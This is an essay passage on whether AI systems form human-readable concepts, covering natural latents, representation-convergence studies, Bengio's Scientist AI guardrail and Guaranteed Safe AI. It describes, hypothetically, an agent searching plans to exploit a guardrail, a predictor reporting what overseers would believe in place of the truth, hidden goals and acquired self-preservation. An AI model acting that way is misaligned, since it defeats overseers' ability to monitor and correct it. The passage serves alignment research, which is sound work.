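### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may be long and impossible for anyone to find. Bob could satisfy mediation by memorising the first 500 flips. His latent would then contain the bias only in the sense that someone could calculate it from the list. In a neural network, the calculation might be so complicated that training would still favour the human simulator over the direct translator, as the Alignment Research Center fears. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate would still have to do the hard work of discovering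 which words go with which natural latents.

Still, it matters that the information is there. The system that stored only V and nT would have had to represent the temperature in some form if it had also had to make two distant samples of the gas, including their molecular motion, independent of each other.

Requiring Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities is a more serious limitation. The AI that overseers worry about predicts better than they do, so it must disagree with them about something. The theorem still applies as long as the two agree about X₁ and X₂. A person and an AI probably agree about how two ordinary photographs of a diamond relate. But if X₁ is the picture on the SmartVault's camera and X₂ is what the owner would find on opening the vault, she and the predictor can disagree about how the two relate, and then the theorem gives her no guarantee.

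It is also unclear which human concepts are natural latents, because the theorem doesn't identify them. Natural latents don't exist for every pair of things. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, for example, but there is no interesting quantity that we could work out exactly from the father's height alone and also from the son's alone. Wentworth and Lorell expect to find natural latents where one feature of a system lasts and the rest gets scrambled. When a deck of cards is shuffled enough, the old order is no guide to the new one, but we can tell from either order which cards are in the deck. Many physical objects last in a similar way while their surroundings change. It is much harder to tell whether "misery" or "consent" behaves like this.

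The theorem also doesn't prove that real minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that captures everything two parts of the world have in common, so it suits a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest summary that a system can recover from either part alone, which is useful if some of its inputs might fail. Both reasons seem good, but they apply only to systems with limited capacity or unreliable inputs, and a very large network may have plenty of capacity.

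If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, good human concepts should survive when an AI finds better ones, just as Newton's gravity survives as an approximation within general relativity. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over into future theories. The AI could also have any number of concepts that people lack. So the hypothesis is mainly a reason to think that people could find their concepts in an AI, and the AI's ontology could still be better than theirs.

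### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth looked for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would make them resemble Yudkowsky's, which are much more pessimistic. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written, in a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, that an AI "is utterly alien on a staggering scale" and that its thoughts are not made of the concepts people use.

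To work out what would follow if that were true, Wentworth starts with a simplified case in which people build AI systems far more powerful than themselves, and human concepts have no faithful translation into those systems' terms. People could not give such an AI human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because nothing in its model would match what the instructions meant. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own category of "humans", and might replace people with something else in that category that needed fewer resources. Tools for inspecting its reasoning would find rough correlations at best, and these would break down in new situations. Wentworth says a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He gives perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. He also thinks that, in a more realistic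 version, translations would exist but be so long that developers would need great precision to instil one.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than the line from his list. He expects some noticeable agreement between an AI and people on purely predictive concepts about the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects more divergence in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have no sense of effort, and so might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He allows, though, that "easy to understand" might be general enough for an AI to have a matching concept. He considers actual human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's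 willingness to let people correct it.

If he is right, agreement about electrons would not help overseers much. An overseer who asks whether a plan is honest, or whether people would approve of it if they understood it, is using the kind of concepts he expects to match worst.

Others in the discussion made a good case that the match could be better. Anyone who wants to predict people has to predict what they will try to do, so an AI that deals with people has a reason to represent what they want. One commenter objected that what people pursue often differs from what they claim to value. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent the claimed values too, because people use them to think about themselves. He compared this to predicting the mistakes students make on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer.

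The theorem gives this reply some support. How hard people find a text affects both how long they take to read it and how many mistakes they make when explaining it, and with enough readers either measurement would reveal the difficulty. So "easy for people to understand" could be close to a natural latent for an AI that studies people, even if the AI never found anything hard itself. But an AI can represent a concept without using it to make decisions. In an extreme case, an AI that simulated the world at the level of quantum fields would contain simulated people with human concepts, yet might choose its own actions without using any of those concepts.

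Yudkowsky also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether current machine-learning methods could reliably point an AI at whatever its builders intended. He doubts they could, even if there were a short mapping from human concepts to the AI's. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One of his hopes is "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and giving it a different target. This plan depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis even more than training does, since someone has to write the new target in the AI's own concepts.

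The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* draws a different line between familiar and alien concepts, separating everyday perceptual concepts from theoretical ones. It argues that more capable AI systems will probably keep perceptual concepts such as "dog" and "table", because there may be no better way to predict what people would call a dog than to use the features they use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien. Since ancient Greece, people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics several times but have kept roughly the same concept of a dog. The essay also predicts that an AI will invent concepts for its own purposes, much as people invented the pawn, which nobody would think of without chess.

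This and Yudkowsky's remark about electrons could both be right. An AI could keep the concept of electrons, as the molecular theory of heat kept temperature, but do most of its physics with new concepts. Its overseers could then find every concept they knew and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

If some concepts fit the world better than others, networks trained separately should come to represent inputs in similar ways. A network's representation of an input is a long list of numbers. The individual numbers in one network's list don't correspond to those in another's, so researchers usually compare which inputs have similar representations within each network.

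Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They mainly measured agreement between networks using mutual nearest neighbours. For each picture in a set, they found the ten pictures that each of two networks placed closest to it. The score is the average share of pictures that appear in both groups of ten, from 0 to 1. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of visual tasks agreed more with one another.

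They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, they compared the picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model with the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for a set of 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

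They suggest several reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Take a network that learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, happened close together in time or come from unrelated moments. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to them approaches

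log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing the two together. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, and both networks learn the same similarities. In reality, no caption contains everything a person sees in a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof doesn't cover such cases.

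Later tests have weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Some measures give wide networks, whose representations contain more numbers, a positive score even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deep networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled pairs would normally reach.

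They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker kind of convergence "Aristotelian", after Plato's student.

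Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. A set of only 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so two networks can agree on a car's neighbours simply because neither has a better option. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the set from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, vision-language agreement held steady, as we would expect if the two share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

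They also tested 55 language models and found that the newest ones no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it partly continued on simpler language tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so detail alone does not explain the difference. They found no significant correlation between mathematical ability and agreement with the vision model. Their results are an answer to the claim that the trend has stopped, but not to the finding about fine distinctions,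 because they used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours.

Their work also helps show what counts as a high score. With good captions, vision and language models scored more than 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that handle the same kind of data, which is still far from 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that networks trained from different random starting points already differ measurably, and that four recent studies using different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the choice of test data also matters, because a representation depends on the input as well as the network.

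These studies test the natural abstraction hypothesis only indirectly. A nearest-neighbour score reflects whatever takes up most of a representation. Two networks could both have a variable for whether a diamond is real and still score badly, because that variable hardly affects which pictures are neighbours. They could also score well because both separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, even if only one can tell a diamond from glass. So a low score doesn't refute the hypothesis, and a high score doesn't show an overseer that a network has the concept she needs. A more direct test would check whether separately trained networks all represent a particular natural latent, such as temperature, in a form that people can extract.

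### Scientific models of matter

Pictures and captions also differ from scientific data. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Most were specialised science models, but a few were general language models. Some models read a molecule as a string of symbols, and others use the position of each atom in space.

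They used four measures. CKNNA concentrates on near neighbours, while distance correlation compares all the distances at once. A third measure estimates the smallest number of variables needed to describe a model's representations, and the last tests whether one model's representation contains information that another's lacks. On CKNNA, string models and atom-position models agreed more closely than any of the vision and language models in the 2024 study. Models of protein sequences and protein structures agreed nearly twice as closely as the best such pairs for small molecules. Models that were better at predicting a material's energy also had representations closer to the best model's.

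The third measure comes closest to the idea of a useful ontology. Despite their different designs, the models needed similar numbers of variables for the same data, about five for a set of small molecules and about ten for a varied set of materials. This suggests that they found similarly compact descriptions, but it doesn't show whether the variables were the same or whether a chemist would recognise them.

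The convergence also had limits. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations because they left out the same important chemical information. On familiar materials, weaker models differed from one another, and models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same design did. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current materials models depend too heavily on limited data to count as general models of matter.

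Another reason for caution is that chemists supplied many of the concepts before training began. Many of these models take lists of atoms as input and learn to predict energies and forces that people calculated with quantum theory. The models then organised atoms in similar ways, but this is weaker evidence that good concepts converge than if they had all started from raw measurements and arrived at atoms.

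### From machines to people

Even strong convergence among machines would not show that they converge with people. Besides describing the same world, networks learn from overlapping internet data, have similar designs and run on the same kinds of chips. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so any human concepts they have may be copied. That would help people oversee today's language models, but an AI that learned mostly from experiments or from its own play might not share those concepts.

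*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related objection that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two networks represent the same things in the world, because both could have picked up the same spurious correlation. The materials models that agreed about unfamiliar molecules show how agreement can come from a shared weakness.

There is very little evidence on the concepts Yudkowsky expects to differ more. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied convergence in static images and text, and hardly at all in models that predict the results of actions. Two networks that group photographs of doors the same way may have quite different concepts of what someone could do with a door.

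*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses recordings of brain activity to test whether the factors that supposedly make networks converge also make them more like human brains. Its prediction that they do depends on a further assumption, that brains share the representation the networks are approaching. That assumption could be false even if the networks do converge, because people have limited memories and their senses pick up only a small part of what instruments can measure. If networks approach whatever representation predicts best, they might come close to human concepts at some stage and then move past them together. Grandmasters have already had to learn chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Several powerful AI systems could likewise agree on a concept that no person has, and an overseer could not detect this by looking for disagreements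 in their reasoning.

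## The view that AI should be built to reason in human-readable concepts

Developers could build an AI that reasons in human concepts from the start, rather than search a finished AI for them. Overseers would then not need to translate the AI's concepts or hope that AI and people form the same ones independently. Of two such proposals, Scientist AI would reason in statements of ordinary language, while Guaranteed Safe AI would check an AI's plans against a mathematical model that experts can inspect. A concern about both is that a model people can read may predict less accurately than one they can't.

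### Variables with names

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build it. He worries that AI systems trained to imitate people and win their approval pick up goals nobody chose, such as self-preservation. A Scientist AI would only estimate probabilities. Scientists could use it to judge hypotheses, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action will cause harm.

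*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics. Each variable is named by a statement and equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. One of the paper's examples is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" can't name a variable because it is neither true nor false, but a statement that somebody said "Hello!" can. Statements can also be mathematics or computer code.

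In the SmartVault, the predictor's variables had no labels, so the owner didn't know which of them, if any, represented the diamond. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that naming latent variables in natural language avoids part of this problem. The owner could ask for the probability of "the diamond is in the vault". The AI doesn't need to have seen that sentence in training, as long as it has learned from other sentences what "diamond", "vault" and "in" mean.

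### What people say and what is true

Most training text consists of claims that somebody made, and many of them are false. The developers of a Scientist AI would therefore tag every record as one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else, including a claim in a scientific paper, is a "communication act", which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a record is true even when the claim is false. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't.

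The tags also let people ask a question in two ways. An ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write, so its answer resembles what some person would say. A Scientist AI could estimate either how likely a guard is to say that the diamond is safe or, under the factual tag, how likely the diamond is to be safe. The human simulator would give the first answer and the direct translator the second, but here one system gives both and the owner chooses between them.

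Few records would have the factual tag, and most of those would come from mathematics, computing and science, so the AI might never learn to use the tag for psychology or history. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever the AI explains why someone made a claim, the possible explanations include the claim being true. The AI then has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, even on subjects where its only evidence is what people have said.

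### People who say the Earth is flat

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after combining a starting judgement with all the data. Each theory W starts with a prior probability P(W), which is higher for theories with shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule then updates it using the data D:

P(W | D) = P(D | W) × P(W) / P(D)

Here P(D | W) is the probability that the theory gave to the data. The probability of a statement y is the average of what the theories predict, weighted by how probable each theory now is:

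P(y | D) = Σ P(y | W, D) × P(W | D)

Suppose two theories of a new drug fit the data equally well and were equally probable to begin with. One gives a 0.1 per cent chance of liver failure and the other gives 40 per cent. Weighting them equally puts the risk at about 20 per cent, which would make most doctors cautious. A system that had settled on the first theory would report 0.1 per cent. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio warns that standard training methods can settle on a single theory in this way.

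In the interview, Bengio applies this to people who say the Earth is flat. The AI records that they said so and looks for the best explanation. One possibility is that the Earth is flat and they have recognized this. Another is that it is round and they belong to a group that shares a false belief for psychological and cultural reasons. Both explanations predict what these people say fairly well, but only the second also fits everything else we know about the Earth.

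Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with flat-Earth posts. Ordinary training would produce a model that repeats the claim unless developers corrected it afterwards, whereas a Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who write such posts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it starts with two equally probable theories, one that the Earth is flat and the other that it is round but a group of people writes that it is flat. The posts are ten times more likely under the first theory, and the records of flights, eclipses and satellites are a billion times more likely under the second. The odds are then 100 million to one in favour of a round Earth. Another million posts would hardly change them, because the second theory already predicts more posts.

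The 2026 theory paper includes a harder claim from a Flat Earth Society FAQ, that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. Dropping a ball in a closed room wouldn't refute this, since the ball would meet the floor just as it does under gravity. The AI has to bring in evidence from elsewhere, as a scientist would. For example, gravity is slightly weaker at the equator than at the poles, which a flat disc accelerating as one piece can't explain.

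Bengio concedes that for most of the topics people care about, the data contain only claims. Nobody can measure what a politician intended in a private meeting, for example, the way they can measure the shape of the Earth. He and his colleagues expect facts to be the best explanation of those claims, because a single fact can account for many reports. If a compound has some property, laboratories in several countries will report it in several languages. This works well when the reports are independent. If every textbook copied the same mistake, copying would explain their agreement about as well as the claim being true would, so the AI should remain unsure.

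### Reasons that affect the answer

A Scientist AI has a second part, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability and uses those probabilities to calculate its answer. Suppose the owner of the SmartVault asks whether the diamond will still be there tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "someone has covered the camera with a photograph". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.2. It estimates the probability that the diamond stays at 0.1 if the statement is true and 0.99 if it is false. The answer is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 81 per cent, and the owner can see that the possibility of a covered camera has lowered it from 99 per cent.

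A language model can write out reasons that had little to do with its answer. In this system, the probabilities of the reasons produce the answer, and training is supposed to penalise inconsistent probabilities. The Explainer could write something misleading, but it can't set the probabilities of its own suggestions. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a proof system in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful prover that nobody has to trust.

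The Predictor, however, is a neural network and can also answer directly. Bengio and colleagues compare this to fast intuition, and the Explainer's route to slow, deliberate reasoning. The readable statements may therefore cover only part of what the system uses. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which predictions must pass through a causal model that people can read.

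### Declining to answer

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk given the year before the theory paper, Bengio (2025) described a Predictor that answers "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. He argued that with enough data and computation, such a system might answer "unknown" even when it has the relevant information, but would not confidently assert something false. That would be enough for a guardrail, which can block any action that the Predictor doesn't confidently rate as safe.

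The theory paper defines this caution with a number ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the Predictor fails when it gives a probability above 95 per cent but the true posterior is below 90 per cent, or when it gives a probability below 5 per cent but the posterior is above 10 per cent. With enough training, the share of the questions people ask on which it fails approaches zero. The proof takes only a few lines because the paper assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions.

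Even if a guardrail rarely fails, an AI that searches through millions of plans for one the guardrail approves may find one that was approved by mistake. Bengio acknowledges in the interview that a separately trained agent could exploit its guardrail this way. He hopes to prevent this by training both as one network, which also estimates its own errors, so that training never pushes the agent towards plans the guardrail can't evaluate reliably. Joint training wouldn't help with agents that other people had built, which are the kind a guardrail would have to check first.

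The guardrail in the theory paper compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. If releasing the answer raises that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A threshold of 1 allows the odds to rise by a factor of up to about 2.7, so the system would withhold the answer.

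### Whether the words keep their meaning

All of this assumes that the variable named "the diamond is in the vault" represents whether the diamond is there. A neural network could instead use the name for what a careful person would conclude, as the human simulator does, and the factual tag alone doesn't rule this out. Bengio raised this possibility at the 2025 talk when asked which part of the programme might be hardest. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out.

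Bengio and colleagues argue that language constrains what a statement can mean, because the statement has to fit with its paraphrases, its translations, the statements it implies and the measurements that bear on it. A variable with a hidden meaning would need a longer description to explain the same evidence, and the prior gives shorter descriptions higher probability. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar penalty on complexity for the reporter. Both approaches could fail because the honest meaning may need the longer description.

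Unlike the SmartVault's videos, human writing often describes cases in which people believed something false, such as a forged painting that fooled the experts for decades. An AI that confused "it is genuine" with "experts think it is genuine" would struggle to explain what happened when someone tested the paint. Such cases should help the AI distinguish truth from belief in general, but they include only deceptions that somebody eventually discovered. Bengio suggests testing for drift by comparing the meanings with those of an ordinary language model. That would catch many mistakes, though a model trained on human text may miss the same things people do.

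### What the safety theorem requires

In the interview, Bengio announced a theory paper with mathematical guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presented the result that July as a formal safety case. The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind a guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified disaster by more than a chosen limit. It states that at every step of training

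P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised networks are grouped by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Formally, the bound requires only that C is finite and that training never produces a network that random initialisation could not have produced. Other conditions are meant to keep the two numbers small. The Bayesian posterior must be the training objective's only minimum. Training must never favour a Predictor because of what happens when people act on its predictions, so developers can't even choose between saved versions by how well each one did after release. The disaster must be hard to cause without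 many coordinated errors. Even a perfect copy of the posterior must be safe behind its guardrail over the whole period of use, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result.

Bengio and colleagues can't calculate R or C directly. To illustrate why R might be tiny, they give an example in which a mental-health chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of networks made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

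But a single misunderstanding can cause many errors. If the Predictor's concept of psychological harm left out growing dependence on the chatbot, it could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, without any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful kind of error is common among networks with the same loss. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The theorem is therefore better evidence against a Predictor with a hidden goal than against one with a missing or mistaken concept.

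Nobody has yet built a system that meets the conditions. The theory paper specifies what the tagging must achieve but gives no finished method. Bengio says the guarantees also require training a network from scratch, although he hopes retraining an existing model on tagged data will show whether it becomes more honest without losing ability.

### Explanations with no short English statement

Some of the best theories may be impossible to state briefly in English. Bengio and colleagues answer first that a theory can be written in mathematics or code of any length, and that every known scientific model could be written this way. In their earlier paper, they also expected a Scientist AI's theories to tend to be interpretable, as those of human science are.

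The preference for short descriptions does favor human-readable theories, but people can't always understand a theory just because it can be written down. Developers could print a protein-predicting network as a program containing 100 million numbers, but that wouldn't make it easier to follow. The preference for brevity wouldn't rule out such a program if every shorter one predicted much worse. Even a short program can use quantities that nobody has a concept for.

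The other answer concerns knowledge that the statements leave out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have beliefs it can't express, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution. A hidden planner in the network would either show up in the Explainer's reasons or have to make many coordinated errors, and the theorem is supposed to make such errors unlikely. Bengio adds in the interview that people would still get an honest answer to any question they asked in natural language.

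If he is right, the Scientist AI would in these cases serve as the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted, though this depends on the same hope that training produces the honest version. The system is also less likely to lose a concept altogether, as the pressure predictor lost temperature, because its training covers statements such as "this container would burn your hand". But overseers would then rely on the accuracy of its answers instead of their own reading of its reasoning.

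Bengio and colleagues argue that the system need not lose any of the predictive power of language models, because it can use the same kinds of network and the same data, with tags added. They haven't tested this. The argument is plausible if the network can answer directly. It would no longer apply if developers made the system base every prediction on statements that people understand, as someone reading its reasoning might want, because the system could then use only what those statements capture.

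### Models that experts can audit

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced the name Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024 for a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas.

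For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how food, exercise and insulin change the patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the chance of a dangerously low reading on any day to be less than one in a million. The verifier would look for a proof that the AI's dosing rules achieve this. Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can do it, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the rules. But a proof based on the wrong equations wouldn't protect the patient, so experts need to be able to audit the equations.

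The specification also depends on the model's ontology. If researchers replaced blood sugar with a better set of variables, they would have to restate the limit in those variables, just as the programmers of the diamond maximiser had to redefine carbon.

Bengio co-wrote the 2024 paper, but he now objects to a requirement that this approach shares with much of the wider effort to make AI safe by design. Proving that an AI is harmless requires a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. He thinks such a formula is essentially impossible to write for matters involving people and society. A Scientist AI would instead take a description of harm in ordinary words and consider several readings of it. Suppose a new policy has a 1 per cent chance of harming farmers under one reading and a 90 per cent chance under another, and the AI gives the first reading a weight of 70 per cent and the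 second 30 per cent. The overall chance of harm is about 28 per cent, and a cautious guardrail would block the policy.

His objection is convincing for "harm" in general, but much less so for an insulin pump, where doctors already agree on dangerous levels of blood sugar. Under his alternative, the guardrail will block more plans when a rule can be read in more ways, including plans that almost everyone would accept. Somebody also still has to decide which disaster to describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and don't try to answer it.

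### Whether a readable model can be strong enough

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, have raised a dilemma for Guaranteed Safe AI. If a readable world model predicts as well as the best opaque one, somebody has already solved the hard problem of putting everything the opaque AI knows into terms people understand. Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this while staying competitive with opaque AI. If the readable model is weaker, the AI may know of dangers that the model leaves out. For example, a proof that no burglar can take the diamond gives little assurance if the model omits the fact about transistors that lets him corrupt the camera. The proof would then mostly confirm what people could have checked without it.

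Defenders of the approach reply that many safety properties can be checked with only a partial model. In chess, a program given only the rules can check that a much stronger program never makes an illegal move. It can also check whether a move lets the opponent force checkmate in two. With about 30 legal moves in each position, the second check covers around 27,000 sequences of moves, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The checker doesn't need any of the concepts that the stronger program uses to choose its moves, including any that no grandmaster has.

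A similar argument applies to drugs, some of which disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking a potassium channel called hERG. In a simple model, the share of channels blocked is c/(c + k), where c is the drug's concentration and k is the concentration that blocks half of them. If k is 30 micromoles per litre and the concentration in the patient never exceeds 0.3, the drug blocks at most about 1 per cent of the channels. A chemist can conclude that this danger is small without knowing how the drug treats the disease or how an AI came up with it.

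These examples weaken the dilemma but don't remove it. The rules of chess cover everything that can happen on the board, whereas the model of the potassium channel covers only one way a drug can do harm. The same drug could break down into something that poisons the liver. A model could prove the drug safe overall only if it included every such route to harm or put an upper limit on the harm from the routes it left out.

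Engineers can sometimes set such a limit without understanding the AI. If an insulin pump holds only two units and a nurse has to refill it, the AI can't deliver ten units at once, however well it reasons. An AI that advises a government has no comparable limit, because its advice works through what people believe and do, and nobody has equations for those that an expert could audit. A partial model is therefore most useful where engineers can restrict what the AI affects. This is possible for many machines, but not for the open-ended work where people would most want an AI with better concepts than their own.

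Guaranteed Safe AI requires mathematics, not English, so a concept's lack of an English name is not an obstacle in itself. But if the best model of a patient's blood sugar is a large neural network, developers can either put the network into the world model, which experts can't usefully audit, or replace it with simple equations and wide margins for error, which experts can audit. An insulin pump relying on the equations would have to give less insulin than the network recommends whenever the margins include dangerously low blood sugar, so the patient's blood sugar would be too high more often.

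## Whether better prediction brings better concepts

Christiano's worry and Wentworth's hope both concern an AI that predicts better than people do. Such an AI would not necessarily have better concepts, because a system can predict well from many local shortcuts without having a unified concept. Imagine a clerk with fifty years of tide records for each of 200 ports. He could forecast high water at every port by noticing that the tide usually comes about 50 minutes later each day, and by correcting for the season and the quirks of each harbour. He would not need to know that the Moon's gravity raises the tides. But his notebooks would not help him forecast tides at a port that had kept no records, and anyone who searched them for the concept of gravity would not find it.

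If AI systems rely on many shortcuts, as the clerk does, science gains less from them than their accuracy suggests. They are also no easier to oversee, since many shortcuts are at least as hard to understand as one strange concept.

### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this possibility with planets, because astronomy went through both stages. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton then explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to problems other than orbits:

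F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million parameters. It received only lists of positions, recorded every week or every six months, and learned to predict the next position. In solar systems it had not trained on, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, the error was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

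To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers used an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit many. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A network that had learned this should treat two moments with the same state alike when learning any new quantity.

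Vafa and colleagues made up 100 such quantities, each a simple function of the state, and retrained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each one. For any two inputs x and x′, they then calculated

I(x, x′) = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²

where m(x) is a copy's prediction for x and the average is over all the copies. The score is zero if the copies always give the two inputs the same answer, and becomes more negative as the answers diverge. They compared these scores with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The match was poor. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

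They also tested the network on force itself. They retrained it on 1 per cent of the true forces acting on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to see what law of gravity the predictions implied. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three left out distance altogether. One of them was

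F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which never exceeded 0.001 in the simulations, this formula gives almost the same force for every planet at every distance.

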